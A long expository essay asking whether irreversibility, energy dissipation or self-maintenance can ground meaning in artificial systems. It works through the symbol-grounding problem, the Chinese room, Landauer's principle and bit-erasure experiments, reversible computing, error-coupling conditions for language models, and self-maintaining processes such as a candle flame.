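# Can irreversibility and metabolic cost ground meaning in artificial systems?

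## The symbol-grounding problem and what a physical answer must show

The symbol-grounding problem is the question of how symbols can have meaning for the system that uses them, without an outside interpreter. It belongs to the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, and it matters to artificial intelligence because computers work by handling symbols. In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, Müller (2009) gives the example of a washing machine that displays the word "End" when it finishes a cycle. The owner reads the word and fetches the laundry. Inside the machine, a circuit has changed state and part of the display has lit up. Müller concludes that the display means something to the person and nothing to the machine. Few people would disagree, but it is harder to say what a system would need for its symbols to mean something to it, since a human brain is also a physical thing whose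 parts change state.

One family of answers draws on physics and biology. An organism must use energy to stay as it is, can die if it gets things wrong, and builds its own body out of what it takes in. A washing machine also uses energy, but not to maintain itself. Perhaps meaning comes from that difference.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gave the problem its name and its standard statement. It defines a symbol system strictly, as a set of physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, that explicit rules combine and recombine purely by their shape. The shapes are arbitrary, just as the word "horse" looks nothing like a horse. The system as a whole must also have a systematic interpretation, so that someone can read its strings as statements about things. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition because,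 although it behaves in accordance with a rule (turn on the furnace below 70 degrees), it contains no explicit statement of the rule. A computer program does meet it, but the problem is that the program's interpretation comes from the people who read its symbols.

Harnad illustrates this with a person who has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry defines a word with other Chinese words, whose entries lead to still more, so the search never reaches a meaning. Someone who already speaks a language would find this very hard but perhaps not impossible, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. In a second version of the example, the learner has no language at all and must learn a first one from the dictionary. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and adds in a footnote that the entire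 body of Chinese literature would not make it easier. The footnote is now relevant to language models. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) asks whether their tokens connect to anything beyond other tokens.

Harnad proposes tying some of the symbols to the senses. A system first forms internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sense organs, such as the shapes of horses on a retina. It can tell how alike two inputs are by laying one copy over another. But the copies are too numerous and blend into each other too much for it to sort horses from mules this way, so it also needs a detector that filters the copies down to the features that separate horses from everything it might confuse with them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn these features from examples with feedback. The detector's output then gets a name, "horse". Once "stripes" has been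 grounded in the same way, the system can describe a zebra as a horse with stripes. Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from that description, and the word "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes".

Harnad writes that the sensory copy of a horse no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and in his scheme the detector alone only produces a reliable response. On his account, symbols have meaning when the names combine into descriptions and the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. If it can do so on a human scale, Harnad counts its meanings as its own. He concedes that this does not guarantee subjective meaning, but holds that nobody can hope to get closer.

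### The Chinese room and the robot reply

Ten years earlier, *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) had already given a reason to doubt that sensors are enough. The paper argued against the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. Its immediate target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer "no", although the story doesn't say so.

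Searle, a philosopher who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to others, and he identifies them all only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the characters he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands nothing of the story. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it does not understand the story either. Some critics reply that he is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and paper, understands. Searle responds that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he contained the whole system, and still not know what the word for hamburger means.

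The robot reply bears more closely on grounding. Its proponents grant that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but argue that a computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs could learn what a hamburger is as a child does, by seeing and handling one. Searle first notes that this gives up the original claim, since it admits that thinking involves more than handling symbols. He then imagines the room, with himself in it, inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors. He doesn't know either of these things, so the camera gives him only more characters to process.

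The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* records an objection to this argument by Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who helped to build the computational theory of mind. Fodor accepted that running a program is not enough for understanding. But he argued that a man shuffling papers in a robot's head is just one, rather odd, way to connect a symbol to a hamburger, and its failure does not show that every connection fails. The thought experiment also applies less well to Harnad's scheme. It replaces a machine's symbol-handling core with a person, but Harnad's scheme has no separate core to replace, because the names depend on sensory processes that are not symbolic. Searle does seem to establish that feeding camera output to a program as further symbols adds no understanding, though some other causal link to the world might.

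Even if a causal link to the world grounds a symbol's meaning, we still need to specify which link. Müller points out that uses of the word "gold" are causally connected to the metal, but also to jewellers' shops, chemistry textbooks and fake gold. In humans, the speaker's wish to talk about the metal seems to be part of what picks it out. A system whose symbols do not yet mean anything has no such wish. Pointing does not help much either, because a finger aimed at a cat is also aimed at an animal and a colour.

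### Original and derived content

Philosophers say that a state has intentionality when it is about something. Its content is what it is about, in the sense that lets it be right or wrong. The sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon because people use it to communicate their beliefs about him. Content like this, which comes from users or designers, is called derived. Original content is content that a state has independently of users or designers, and human thoughts are usually taken to have it.

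Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, illustrate derived content with an American vending machine that enters an internal state, Q, when it accepts a quarter. A metal slug sometimes puts it into Q too, and people call this a mistake. But the machine counts as a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters or slugs, only because of the purposes of its makers and users. Panama's quarter-balboa coins issued from 1966 to 1984 had the same weight, size and metal as US quarters. If someone ships the machine to Panama to accept these coins, the quarter-balboa becomes the right coin and a US quarter counts as a slug. The content of Q and what counts as an error then change, although the mechanism does not.

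In the same article, Dennett extends this view from vending machines to people. He argues that a shopping list on paper has derived content, and that whatever stores a remembered list in the brain has exactly the same status. Fodor and Searle disagree. They hold that there is a fact about what a person is thinking, whether or not any interpreter could discover it. If Dennett is right, there is no original content for a physical theory to explain. The physical answers therefore depend on his being wrong, and they need a difference between the organism and the vending machine that holds however anyone describes the two.

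Dennett suggests that what state Q means on the machine's first day in Panama depends on whether somebody selected the machine for its ability to detect balboas. Teleosemantics extends this idea to living things. It holds that a state's content depends on the job for which natural or deliberate selection preserved the mechanism that produces it. Teleosemantics is a rival to the physical answers because it grounds content in a history of selection, which is not an expenditure of energy and need not involve a body at risk today.

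### No meaning at the start

A proposed solution can fail by assuming what it should explain. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight strategies from the preceding fifteen years and found this fault in all of them. Their zero semantic commitment condition, which they restate in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, forbids a solution to presuppose that the system starts with meanings or to let an outsider who already has meanings put them in. Sensors, motors, algorithms and learning rules are permitted, provided that none of them is semantic to begin with. The ability to form representations was the hardest to obtain under this condition, because assuming it begs the question, but a theory cannot account for even simple abstract categories without it.

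Taddeo and Floridi's own proposal starts from action. When a robot turns left, the turn puts one machine inside it into a particular internal state. A second machine, which operates on the first machine's states, attaches a symbol to that state, so the symbol names the action without a trainer having labelled anything. At this stage the symbol names the turn itself, not any goal the turn may serve, such as avoiding an obstacle. Taddeo and Floridi insist on excluding goals so that their account doesn't presuppose meaning, and they add communication and artificial evolution only later. However, this first step seems to leave no way for the symbol to misname an action, because even an action performed at random or incorrectly fixes what the symbol names.

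Müller (2015) argues in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that nothing can satisfy the condition, not even Taddeo and Floridi's own proposal, and that the role of a system's goals needs rethinking. A goal that a designer writes into a robot clearly comes from outside. A goal that arises from chemistry might not violate the condition, and Taddeo and Floridi mention sunflowers, which turn to the light without needing any semantic resources. Several of the physical answers depend on this possibility. They allow purposes on the ground that a living thing's purposes come from the way it is made.

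### Entropy, usable energy and metabolism

In his Chinese room argument, Searle concluded that understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, not its program, and he compared it to photosynthesis and lactation. He did not say which powers matter, but he thought other chemistries might have them too and left the question to empirical research. The physical answers also try to identify these powers, and most of the candidates come from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work.

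An object's entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of its parts fit what can be observed from outside. Heat flowing into a body at a steady temperature T raises the body's entropy by the amount of heat divided by T. If a cup of coffee at 350 kelvin (77 °C) cools by about a degree and loses 1,000 joules to a room at 293 kelvin (20 °C), the coffee's entropy falls by 1,000/350, or about 2.86, joules per kelvin, and the room's rises by 1,000/293, or about 3.41. Total entropy therefore rises by about 0.56 joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics states that the total entropy of an isolated system never decreases, apart from tiny, brief fluctuations.

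No energy is lost in this process, but some of it becomes useless. An ideal engine running between the coffee and the room could have turned about 163 of the 1,000 joules into work, such as lifting a weight. (The figure is the room's temperature times the entropy produced.) The cooling wasted this usable energy as heat, a loss called dissipation. The cooling is also irreversible. A heat pump could rewarm the coffee by returning the 1,000 joules, but it would need at least 163 joules of work, and any real pump would need more and would raise entropy elsewhere. A change is irreversible in this sense if it cannot be undone without using more energy and raising entropy in the surroundings.

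A cup of coffee left alone cools to room temperature and then stops changing, a state called equilibrium. A salt crystal in a sealed jar stays ordered for years without any supply of energy, but a whirlpool over a drain lasts only while water runs through it. Physicists describe systems like the whirlpool, which need a flow of energy to keep their order, as far from equilibrium. Living things are far from equilibrium too, but they also have a metabolism, the chemical activity by which an organism takes in energy and matter and rebuilds itself from them. Unlike a whirlpool, which doesn't make its water or basin, a cell makes its own membrane and the enzymes that build it.

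None of these terms refers to meaning, so an account built on them starts out satisfying the zero semantic commitment condition. But energy and temperature are not about anything, so the account still has much to explain about how meaning could arise from them.

### Cost, stakes and self-production

Three proposals draw on this physics, and people often confuse them. According to the cost proposal, a state has meaning because producing it required the system to dissipate energy or change irreversibly. The proposal is attractive because it identifies a measurable difference between a physical record and an abstract symbol. For one operation, erasing a bit, there is even a theoretical minimum dissipation, known as Landauer's bound. But cooling coffee also dissipates energy, and it means nothing, which is a problem for the claim that dissipation is sufficient for meaning. The claim that dissipation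 is necessary is far safer, because practically everything that happens in a brain or computer dissipates some energy. For the same reason, this requirement cannot distinguish systems that have meaning from those that don't.

The stakes proposal holds that states mean something to a system when the system has something to lose by acting wrongly, and that this loss must follow from the system's own nature. A chess program can lose a game, but winning is, as Dennett and Haugeland put it, an artificial and derived goal, and losing does the program no harm. An animal that eats the wrong berry dies. Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, thinks that a robot with layered systems of bodily regulation might ground emotion and meaning, so the proposal does not obviously confine meaning to organisms. It combines two claims, and one can accept either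 without the other. The first is that stakes are sufficient for meaning, which implies that every system that can perish by its own errors has states with content, however simple it is. The second is that stakes are necessary, which implies that a system indifferent to its own future cannot mean anything by its symbols, whatever it says or does.

The self-production proposal is the most demanding. On this proposal, meaning belongs to systems that continually produce their own parts and boundary, a process called autopoiesis. If self-production is sufficient for meaning, then meaning belongs to every bacterium and every blade of grass. Treating self-production as necessary rules out meaning in any robot assembled from parts that other machines made, even one that talks well, repairs roads and runs from danger.

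The proposals are linked. A physical system that produces itself must dissipate energy, and if it can fail to produce itself, it has something to lose. The reverse implications do not hold. An electric heater dissipates energy with nothing at stake, and a robot might depend on finding a charger while making none of its own parts. Evidence for one proposal therefore gives little support to the others. Suppose someone measures the energy a cell uses to sense its surroundings. The measurement supports the claim that sensing requires energy. It does not show that this energy use is what makes the cell's state about anything, because the cell can also die and must build its own body, and any of these three facts could be responsible.

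There is also disagreement about whether a simulation can be the real thing. Searle remarks that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. All three proposals, taken strictly, imply something similar about a simulated organism, because although the computer uses electricity, no organism starves when a number in memory falls to zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers holds that a simulation is the real thing when the property in question depends only on how the parts are organised. Simulated rain does not meet this condition. The line between a copy and the real thing is less clear for an artificial heart, which pumps real blood. Physics alone does not settle whether meaning is more like wetness or more like pumping, so a defender of the physical answers has to argue that it is more like wetness.

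### Five tests

The arguments so far yield five tests for any account of this kind.

1. Ownership. The content must belong to the system itself and must not be on loan from users, designers or observers.
2. Aim. The state must be about one thing and not another, as a thought about a US quarter is not a thought about a balboa.
3. Error. The state must be able to be wrong.
4. Reach. The account must extend to things that are absent, do not exist or are abstract.
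5. Scarcity. The account must not find content everywhere.

What a state is about and whether it can be in error depend on each other. If a state is about whatever triggers it, then a slug that puts the vending machine into state Q is one of the things Q is about, and the machine has made no mistake. Accepting the slug is an error only if there is a reason to exclude slugs from Q's content, and in the vending machine only the owners supply that reason. A physical account has to find it in the machine or organism itself.

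The test of reach has always been difficult for causal theories. Dennett and Haugeland point out that people have believed in Poseidon and phlogiston, that a person can want a two-ton diamond though one may never exist, and that an idea can be about the number 7. None of these objects can act on anybody's senses or threaten anybody's life. A simple system may well fail this test and still have modest content if it passes the tests of ownership, aim and error. In that case, an account that fits the simple system is incomplete rather than wrong as an account of human thought.

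Scarcity is a requirement on theories more than on systems. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He admits that he asserts this without argument, and a determined opponent need not accept it. His other objection, that stomachs and hurricanes also process information at some level of description, is harder to reject. If processing information is enough for a mind, then minds are everywhere, and the theory no longer explains what distinguishes minds from livers.

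A proposed condition for meaning can be too weak or too strong. It is too weak if it is met by something whose states fail the test of ownership, aim or error and so mean nothing. One such case refutes the claim that the condition is sufficient. Giving off heat, for example, is too weak a condition. A condition is too strong if something that has content fails to meet it, and one such case refutes the claim that the condition is necessary. Having a human brain is too strong a condition if a dog's perception of its food bowl has content. A condition can also be both. Requiring carbon would admit coal and exclude Searle's imagined Martians, who may think even though their brains are made of different stuff.

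None of the five tests is a test for consciousness, though several writers treat meaning and consciousness together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle came to hold that original content must at least potentially be conscious, and Harnad later argued that even a robot with well-grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding. Dennett objects that this confuses having meaning with being aware of it. Meaning and consciousness do seem to occur without each other in ordinary life. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that London is crowded, and Searle himself notes that people can feel undirected anxiety, which is not about anything. A bacterium might have a state that is about sugar, and can be wrong about sugar, without feeling anything.

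## Erasing a bit in a computer chip: meaning from irreversible cost

The cost proposal traces meaning to dissipation or irreversible change. Computer memory is a good place to test it because physics sets an exact minimum for the heat a memory cell must release when it loses one bit of information.

### Landauer's principle

A memory cell stores a bit by being in one of two physical states, 0 or 1. Erasing the bit sets the cell to 0, whatever it held before. Both starting states lead to the same final state, so no one inspecting the cell afterwards can tell which one it started in. Erasure is therefore logically irreversible, which means that its output does not determine its input. Many ordinary logic gates are also logically irreversible. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs.

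In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that every such operation must release heat. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a short derivation. Suppose a cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. Its entropy is then k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693. After the erasure only one state is possible, so the entropy is zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Their gain equals the heat they receive divided by their temperature T, so the cell must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin (27 °C).

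Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, state that merging n equally likely states into m equally likely states releases at least kT ln(n/m) of heat. The minimum for merging eight states into two is therefore twice the minimum for erasing one bit. The minimum depends on how uncertain the starting state was, so resetting a cell that was certain to hold 0 need not release any heat.

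Condon and colleagues also correct a common confusion between logical irreversibility, which is the loss of a record, and thermodynamic irreversibility, which is the loss of usable energy. Talk of the "irreversible cost" of information tends to conflate the two, but either can happen without the other. Their example is a single gas particle in a cylinder, which represents 1 when it is in the top half and 0 when it is in the bottom half. Pushing a piston down until only the bottom half is left erases the bit. If the piston moves slowly enough, the work it does flows into the surroundings as heat, and letting the piston rise equally slowly draws the heat back in and returns the work. The particle is then equally likely to be in either half, so the energy has been recovered but the old value of the bit has not.

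### Measurements on beads and chips

The heat involved is so small that nobody tested the principle directly for about fifty years. The first experiment, which Bérut and colleagues describe in full, used a glass bead held in water between two laser traps, one for 0 and one for 1. The heat approached Landauer's bound as the erasures became slower, but at most about 95 percent of erasures left the bead in the right trap.

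Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, erased a bit completely. A camera tracked a fluorescent bead 200 nanometres wide, and a computer updated the electric force on it every 10 milliseconds, so that the bead moved as if it were in a landscape with two valleys. To erase the bit, the computer lowered the hill between the valleys, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the hill again and removed the tilt. The bead ended in the right-hand valley wherever it began. Extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, the average work was 0.71 kT, with an uncertainty of 0.03, and Landauer's principle predicts 0.693 kT. In a control experiment, the computer lowered and raised the hill without the tilt, so the bead could end in either valley and no information was lost. The work fell to 0.05 kT. This is good evidence that the work goes into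 merging two states into one and not into moving the bead.

Erasing a bit is less efficient in real computer memory than it was with the bead. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, counted single electrons in a silicon cell of the type that computers use as working memory (DRAM), which stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. Even when the team allowed effectively unlimited time, the erasure released more heat than the bound. Unlike the bead, which had two valleys to rest in, a capacitor has only one resting charge, so a stored bit is always out of equilibrium. When the erasure begins, the charge relaxes towards that resting value and wastes energy, however slowly the erasure is done.

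Whole computations are even further from the bound. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), one 32-bit arithmetic operation on a 7-nanometre chip uses 1.31 picojoules, about 460 million times the minimum for erasing a bit. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the practical lower limit for present chip technology near 0.1 picojoules per operation, about 35 million times the minimum. The comparison is rough because one operation involves many bits, but Landauer's principle accounts for almost none of the heat a data centre gives off.

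### Attempts to derive meaning from the bound

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) makes the most ambitious attempt to derive meaning from this physics. It starts with an agent that has limited memory, computing power and energy. Raw sensory input almost never repeats exactly, so an agent that treated every input as unique could never learn what follows what. Even an image of 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible patterns. Someone who saw ten random patterns a second for 80 years would have roughly one chance in four billion of seeing any pattern twice. The agent therefore has to sort its inputs into far fewer classes, ignoring differences in noise, lighting and viewpoint. Li calls these classes semantic states, and treats two observations as having the same meaning when the agent cannot distinguish them causally.

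An agent with power P can erase at most P/(kT ln 2) bits per second. From this Li postulates a "Semantic Constant", B, which limits the complexity of any single step from one semantic state to the next. To model a complicated world within that limit, the agent needs states that are discrete, so that noise does not corrupt them, and combinable, so that it can update one part of a situation without representing the whole again. It also needs rules for linking those states that it can reuse in new situations. Languages have discrete, combinable and reusable elements, and Li concludes that any scalable intelligence must develop a language-like layer.

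The argument about repetition is reasonable, but it would hold even if energy were unlimited. The energy limit hardly constrains anything. Li relates the human value of B to the brain's 20 watts, and at body temperature Li's formula allows about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, enough to wipe the raw data of more than four trillion high-definition video streams. Li also measures the complexity of a step by the length of its shortest description, which Landauer's principle does not limit. A short instruction such as "set every bit to zero" can erase a whole memory, while a reshuffling of the same bits that takes a long description may erase nothing.

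Even if physics did force agents to sort their inputs, sorting would not be enough for meaning. Dennett and Haugeland's vending machine cannot tell quarters from slugs, so by Li's criterion the two have the same meaning for it. The account therefore fails the test of error, just as simple causal theories do.

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, also starts from irreversibility. Fagan treats a piece of information as a stable physical state, like the bead resting in one valley, and argues that a system must give up a conserved quantity, such as energy or angular momentum, to form or destroy such states irreversibly. The theory defines intelligence, not meaning. An agent's intelligence is the goal-directed work it achieves per unit of information irreversibly processed, so more irreversible processing for the same work means lower intelligence. Irreversibility is an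 unlikely source of meaning here, because a good agent keeps it low. The goal comes from a mathematical filter that selects which of the agent's effects are relevant to a task. Whoever applies the theory has to supply the filter, so the goal is not yet the agent's own.

### Cost does not follow truth

Every working chip dissipates energy, whether it stores medical records or random digits. For the same reason, *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) rejects dissipation as a way to tell a person from an AI copy of that person.

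The energy needed to erase a symbol also does not depend on whether the symbol is true. Suppose a memory cell in a burglar alarm holds 1 when a window is open. If the sensor sticks, the cell may hold 1 while the window is shut, and resetting this false 1 takes exactly as much energy as resetting a true one. The energy does depend on the charge in the cell. Chen and Limmer (2026), in *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*, modelled the ordinary way of erasing a DRAM cell and found that a stored 1 releases about CV²/2 of heat on average, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage, while a stored 0 releases none. If an engineer rewired the alarm so that 0 stood for an open window, the heat would come from erasing the "shut" message instead of the "open" one. We therefore cannot tell from the heat that the bit is about a window, or that it is wrong.

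Landauer's principle also raises a problem of timing. *Dissipative Learning* (2026), which builds a theory of adaptive learning on dissipation, applies the principle's minimum energy dissipation to any system that acquires, maintains or erases information. Brunet points out that the minimum applies only to erasure, and that a system with suitably prepared blank memory can in principle copy information without dissipating that much energy. The alarm could then record the open window with almost no dissipation and be subject to the minimum only when it erased the record. If this dissipation were the source of meaning, the bit would acquire its meaning only when it was erased.

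Bare cost is therefore too weak a condition, since states that fail the tests of aim and error meet it too.

### Reversible computers

Reversible computing also challenges the weaker claim that cost is necessary for meaning but not sufficient. Landauer thought that a computer could avoid erasure only by recording every step, which would soon fill its memory. As Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) explains, Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett found a way around this problem in 1973. The machine runs a calculation forwards, keeping the intermediate results, and copies the answer. It then runs the calculation backwards to clear the intermediate results reversibly, instead of erasing them. This takes extra time or memory, and the machine must still keep its original input, because a sum of 4, for example, could come from 2 and 2 or from 1 and 3.

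Reversible logic gates have no fundamental minimum dissipation, DeBenedictis writes in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026). In one of the experiments supporting this, described in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), moving charge without erasing known information dissipated much less than kT ln 2. In practice some heat always remains, and in 2022 Hannah Earley, then at Cambridge, calculated how it falls as a reversible computer runs more slowly. In August 2025, a test chip from her company Vaire Computing, called Ice River, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Engineers are still far from the theoretical ideal. DeBenedictis reports that about a dozen research programmes have built chips that recycle their energy, but none has reached commercial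 scale. If such a chip does erase a bit, it dissipates much more than Landauer's minimum because, as *RENESIS* (2026) explains, the gate loses its whole stored charge.

Suppose that some program's states have content when it runs on an ordinary computer. An engineer moves it to a reversible computer, where it gives the same answers for the same reasons but produces a thousandth of the heat. If meaning requires a certain amount of dissipation, the program's states could lose their content because someone slowed the clock to reduce the heat. That seems absurd, which suggests that the requirement is too strong. If any amount of dissipation is enough, the reversible machine meets the requirement, but so does every other process in a computer.

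The defender can still consistently deny that any computer has content, in which case the reversible machine is not a counterexample. But ordinary computers dissipate plenty of energy, so if they lack content, it must be because they lack something other than dissipation.

### Coupling error to state and energy

In *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, Gamal Eldin (2026) accepts that erasing a wrong symbol takes as much energy as erasing a right one, and proposes two conditions under which error would make a physical difference. The paper is about uncertainty, not meaning, but its conditions give error a role that the energy used in erasure does not.

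Both conditions refer to an error signal, e, a mismatch the system itself can compute, such as the gap between a prediction and the next observation. The error can't be defined as distance from the truth, because no system has the truth to compare against. S is the system's physical state.

- **Informational coupling:** the error signal determines how the state changes. In symbols, I(eₜ; ΔSₜ₊₁) > 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.
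- **Energetic coupling:** the energy that the system can be expected to dissipate rises with the size of the error. In symbols, ∂E[E_cost | e]/∂|e| > 0.

A system that meets neither condition is thermodynamically decoupled. Gamal Eldin calls uncertainty descriptive if it carries information about the system's errors, and regulatory if it affects the system's later state or its energy use. A language model's uncertainty could in principle predict the model's mistakes perfectly without being regulatory.

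For a language model, S consists of its parameters (the numbers set during training) and any persistent memory. Gamal Eldin compares training with inference, the use of a trained model to produce text.

| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Change at every step | Stay fixed |
| Error | Determines how the parameters change | Plays no part in the computation |
| Uncertainty | Can be regulatory | Descriptive at most |
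| Energy | The same per step, however large the error | The same per token (a word or piece of a word), right or wrong |
| Coupling | Informational only | Neither kind |

Training lacks energetic coupling because overwriting a stored number takes the same energy whether the number changes a lot or a little.

The inference column needs two qualifications. Gamal Eldin's proof covers the parameters but not persistent memory, although the definition includes both. A model that runs a test that fails and saves a note about the failure would seem to be informationally coupled even though its parameters stay fixed. The proof also shows that right and wrong tokens take the same number of operations, but not that they use the same amount of energy. Chen and Limmer's memory cell uses different amounts of energy for different data. That variation is probably unrelated to error, but only a measurement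 could confirm this.

### What the language models' uncertainty showed

Gamal Eldin also used Shannon entropy to measure how uncertain four models were on problems of increasing difficulty. Shannon entropy describes how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens and has nothing to do with heat. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while a 99-to-1 preference between them gives 0.056.

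Three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, each attempted 18 physics and mathematics tasks, in three categories of six. The first category asked for well-known results, such as the orbital period of a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth. The second changed the rules, for instance by making gravity weaken with distance to the power 2.5. The third went further, with cases such as a five-dimensional curved space. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 1,000 mathematics problems at each of three levels, from grade-school arithmetic to hard competition problems.

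| Model | Accuracy, easiest to hardest | Mean entropy in nats, easiest to hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 67%, 17%, 17% | 0.339, 0.361, 0.357 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 67%, 0%, 17% | 0.360, 0.354, 0.332 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 100%, 67%, 17% | 0.091, 0.103, 0.102 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0%, 81.9%, 61.8% | 0.172, 0.167, 0.186 |

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 33 percentage points, while its mean entropy changed by only 0.019 nats. On average, the model was about as confident on problems it often got wrong as on those it nearly always got right.

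This finding concerns only averages for whole categories, which cannot show whether entropy separates right answers from wrong ones within a category. Gamal Eldin cites earlier work in which it does so better than chance. The calculation averages over every token of a response, which dilutes any uncertainty concentrated in the answer itself, and it uses only the ten most likely tokens at each step. With six tasks per category, there is statistical evidence that the averages are equal only for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. For the other models, the data may be too noisy to reveal a difference. An earlier version of the paper treated independence between entropy and accuracy as equivalent to decoupling, and concluded that entropy gives no sign of which answers are wrong. The November 2026 version withdraws both claims. The case for decoupling now rests on the fixed parameters and the fixed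 number of operations, so it would hold even if entropy had followed accuracy exactly.

Gamal Eldin considers models that reason at length before answering to be the strongest objection. These models often write more on harder problems, and every extra token uses energy, so the energy per answer may well rise with the model's uncertainty. Gamal Eldin replies first that the parameters still do not change, because the extra reasoning is a policy learned in training, and second that the model performs more operations, but an error does not make any operation use more energy. The second reply seems weak, since the definition requires only that expected energy use rise with error. Nerve cells also respond largely by firing more often, not by using more energy each time they fire, and Gamal Eldin offers nervous systems as an example of coupling. Gamal Eldin leaves open whether a model that corrects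 itself within a conversation has a limited form of regulation, and did not measure the energy used per response.

### A heater that meets both conditions

Even a simple electric heater can meet both conditions. A heater set to 20 °C might draw 500 watts for every degree the room is below that, or 1,500 watts at 17 °C. Its circuit computes the error signal, which is the gap between the setting and the thermometer reading. A larger error makes the heater dissipate more energy, so it is energetically coupled. The error also determines how hot the heating element becomes, so the heater is informationally coupled. The element's heat is temporary, unlike a change in a model's parameters, but a heater can also store a running total of past errors and adjust its power accordingly, as many industrial controllers do. By Gamal Eldin's definition, such a heater is more fully coupled than a language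 model in training, which meets only the informational condition.

Few people would say that the thermometer reading means anything to the heater. The heater registers an error at 17 °C only because its owner set it to 20. If the owner turns the dial down to 17, the error disappears although the room is no warmer, much as moving the vending machine to Panama swapped which coins counted as quarters and which as slugs. John McCarthy, who was willing to credit thermostats with beliefs, might have said that the reading does mean something to the heater. He would then have had to say the same about the speed reading in a car's cruise control, which burns more fuel the further the car falls below its set speed.

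Coupling also seems too strong a requirement for individual states. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia may never meet any evidence against it. The belief then produces no error signal and takes no more energy than the correct one would, but it is still about Australia and still wrong.

The heater has no standard of its own. Brunet proposes that the important question about a system is who bears the consequences of what happens to it, and we can't tell that from how much energy the system dissipates. The heater has nothing to lose if it misreads the temperature all winter, but its owner is cold and pays the bill.

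## A candle flame: meaning from self-maintenance

Unlike an electric heater, a candle flame produces some of the conditions it needs to keep going. Its heat melts the wax, which soaks up the wick and turns to vapour, the flame's fuel. The heat also makes the air rise, which carries off waste gases and draws in fresh oxygen. If the flame cools too far, these processes stop and it goes out, whereas the heater stays intact when it is cold.

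*The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2008) builds a theory of meaning on differences in how things persist. An atom lasts, even sealed off from everything else, unless something hits it hard enough to break it up. A flame is far from equilibrium, so sealing it in a jar puts it out. Some far-from-equilibrium processes depend entirely on outside help, as a reaction in a vat depends on pumps to supply its chemicals. But a flame helps keep itself going, and Bickhard calls such processes self-maintenant.

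### From self-maintenance to function

On this account, anything that helps a far-from-equilibrium process persist serves a function for it. The rising air serves a function for the flame because it brings oxygen. This function doesn't depend on people having designed the candle, since rising air does the same for a fire that lightning starts in a dead tree. A part can also have a function that it fails to serve. A heart that stops beating still has the function of pumping blood, because the rest of the body can work only if something in that place pumps.

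On the main rival view, kidneys have the function of filtering blood because natural selection preserved them for doing so. Bickhard argues against this view with a thought experiment from Ruth Millikan, a leading defender of teleosemantics. A lion comes into existence by chance, identical in every molecule to a lion in the zoo. It has no ancestors, so on the rival view its kidneys have no function, even though they filter its blood normally. Bickhard concludes that functions of this historical kind make no difference to how an animal works. He adds that selection can favour an organ only if the organ is already useful. Neither argument is decisive. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery because of its history, and "useful" here might mean only that animals with the organ left more offspring.

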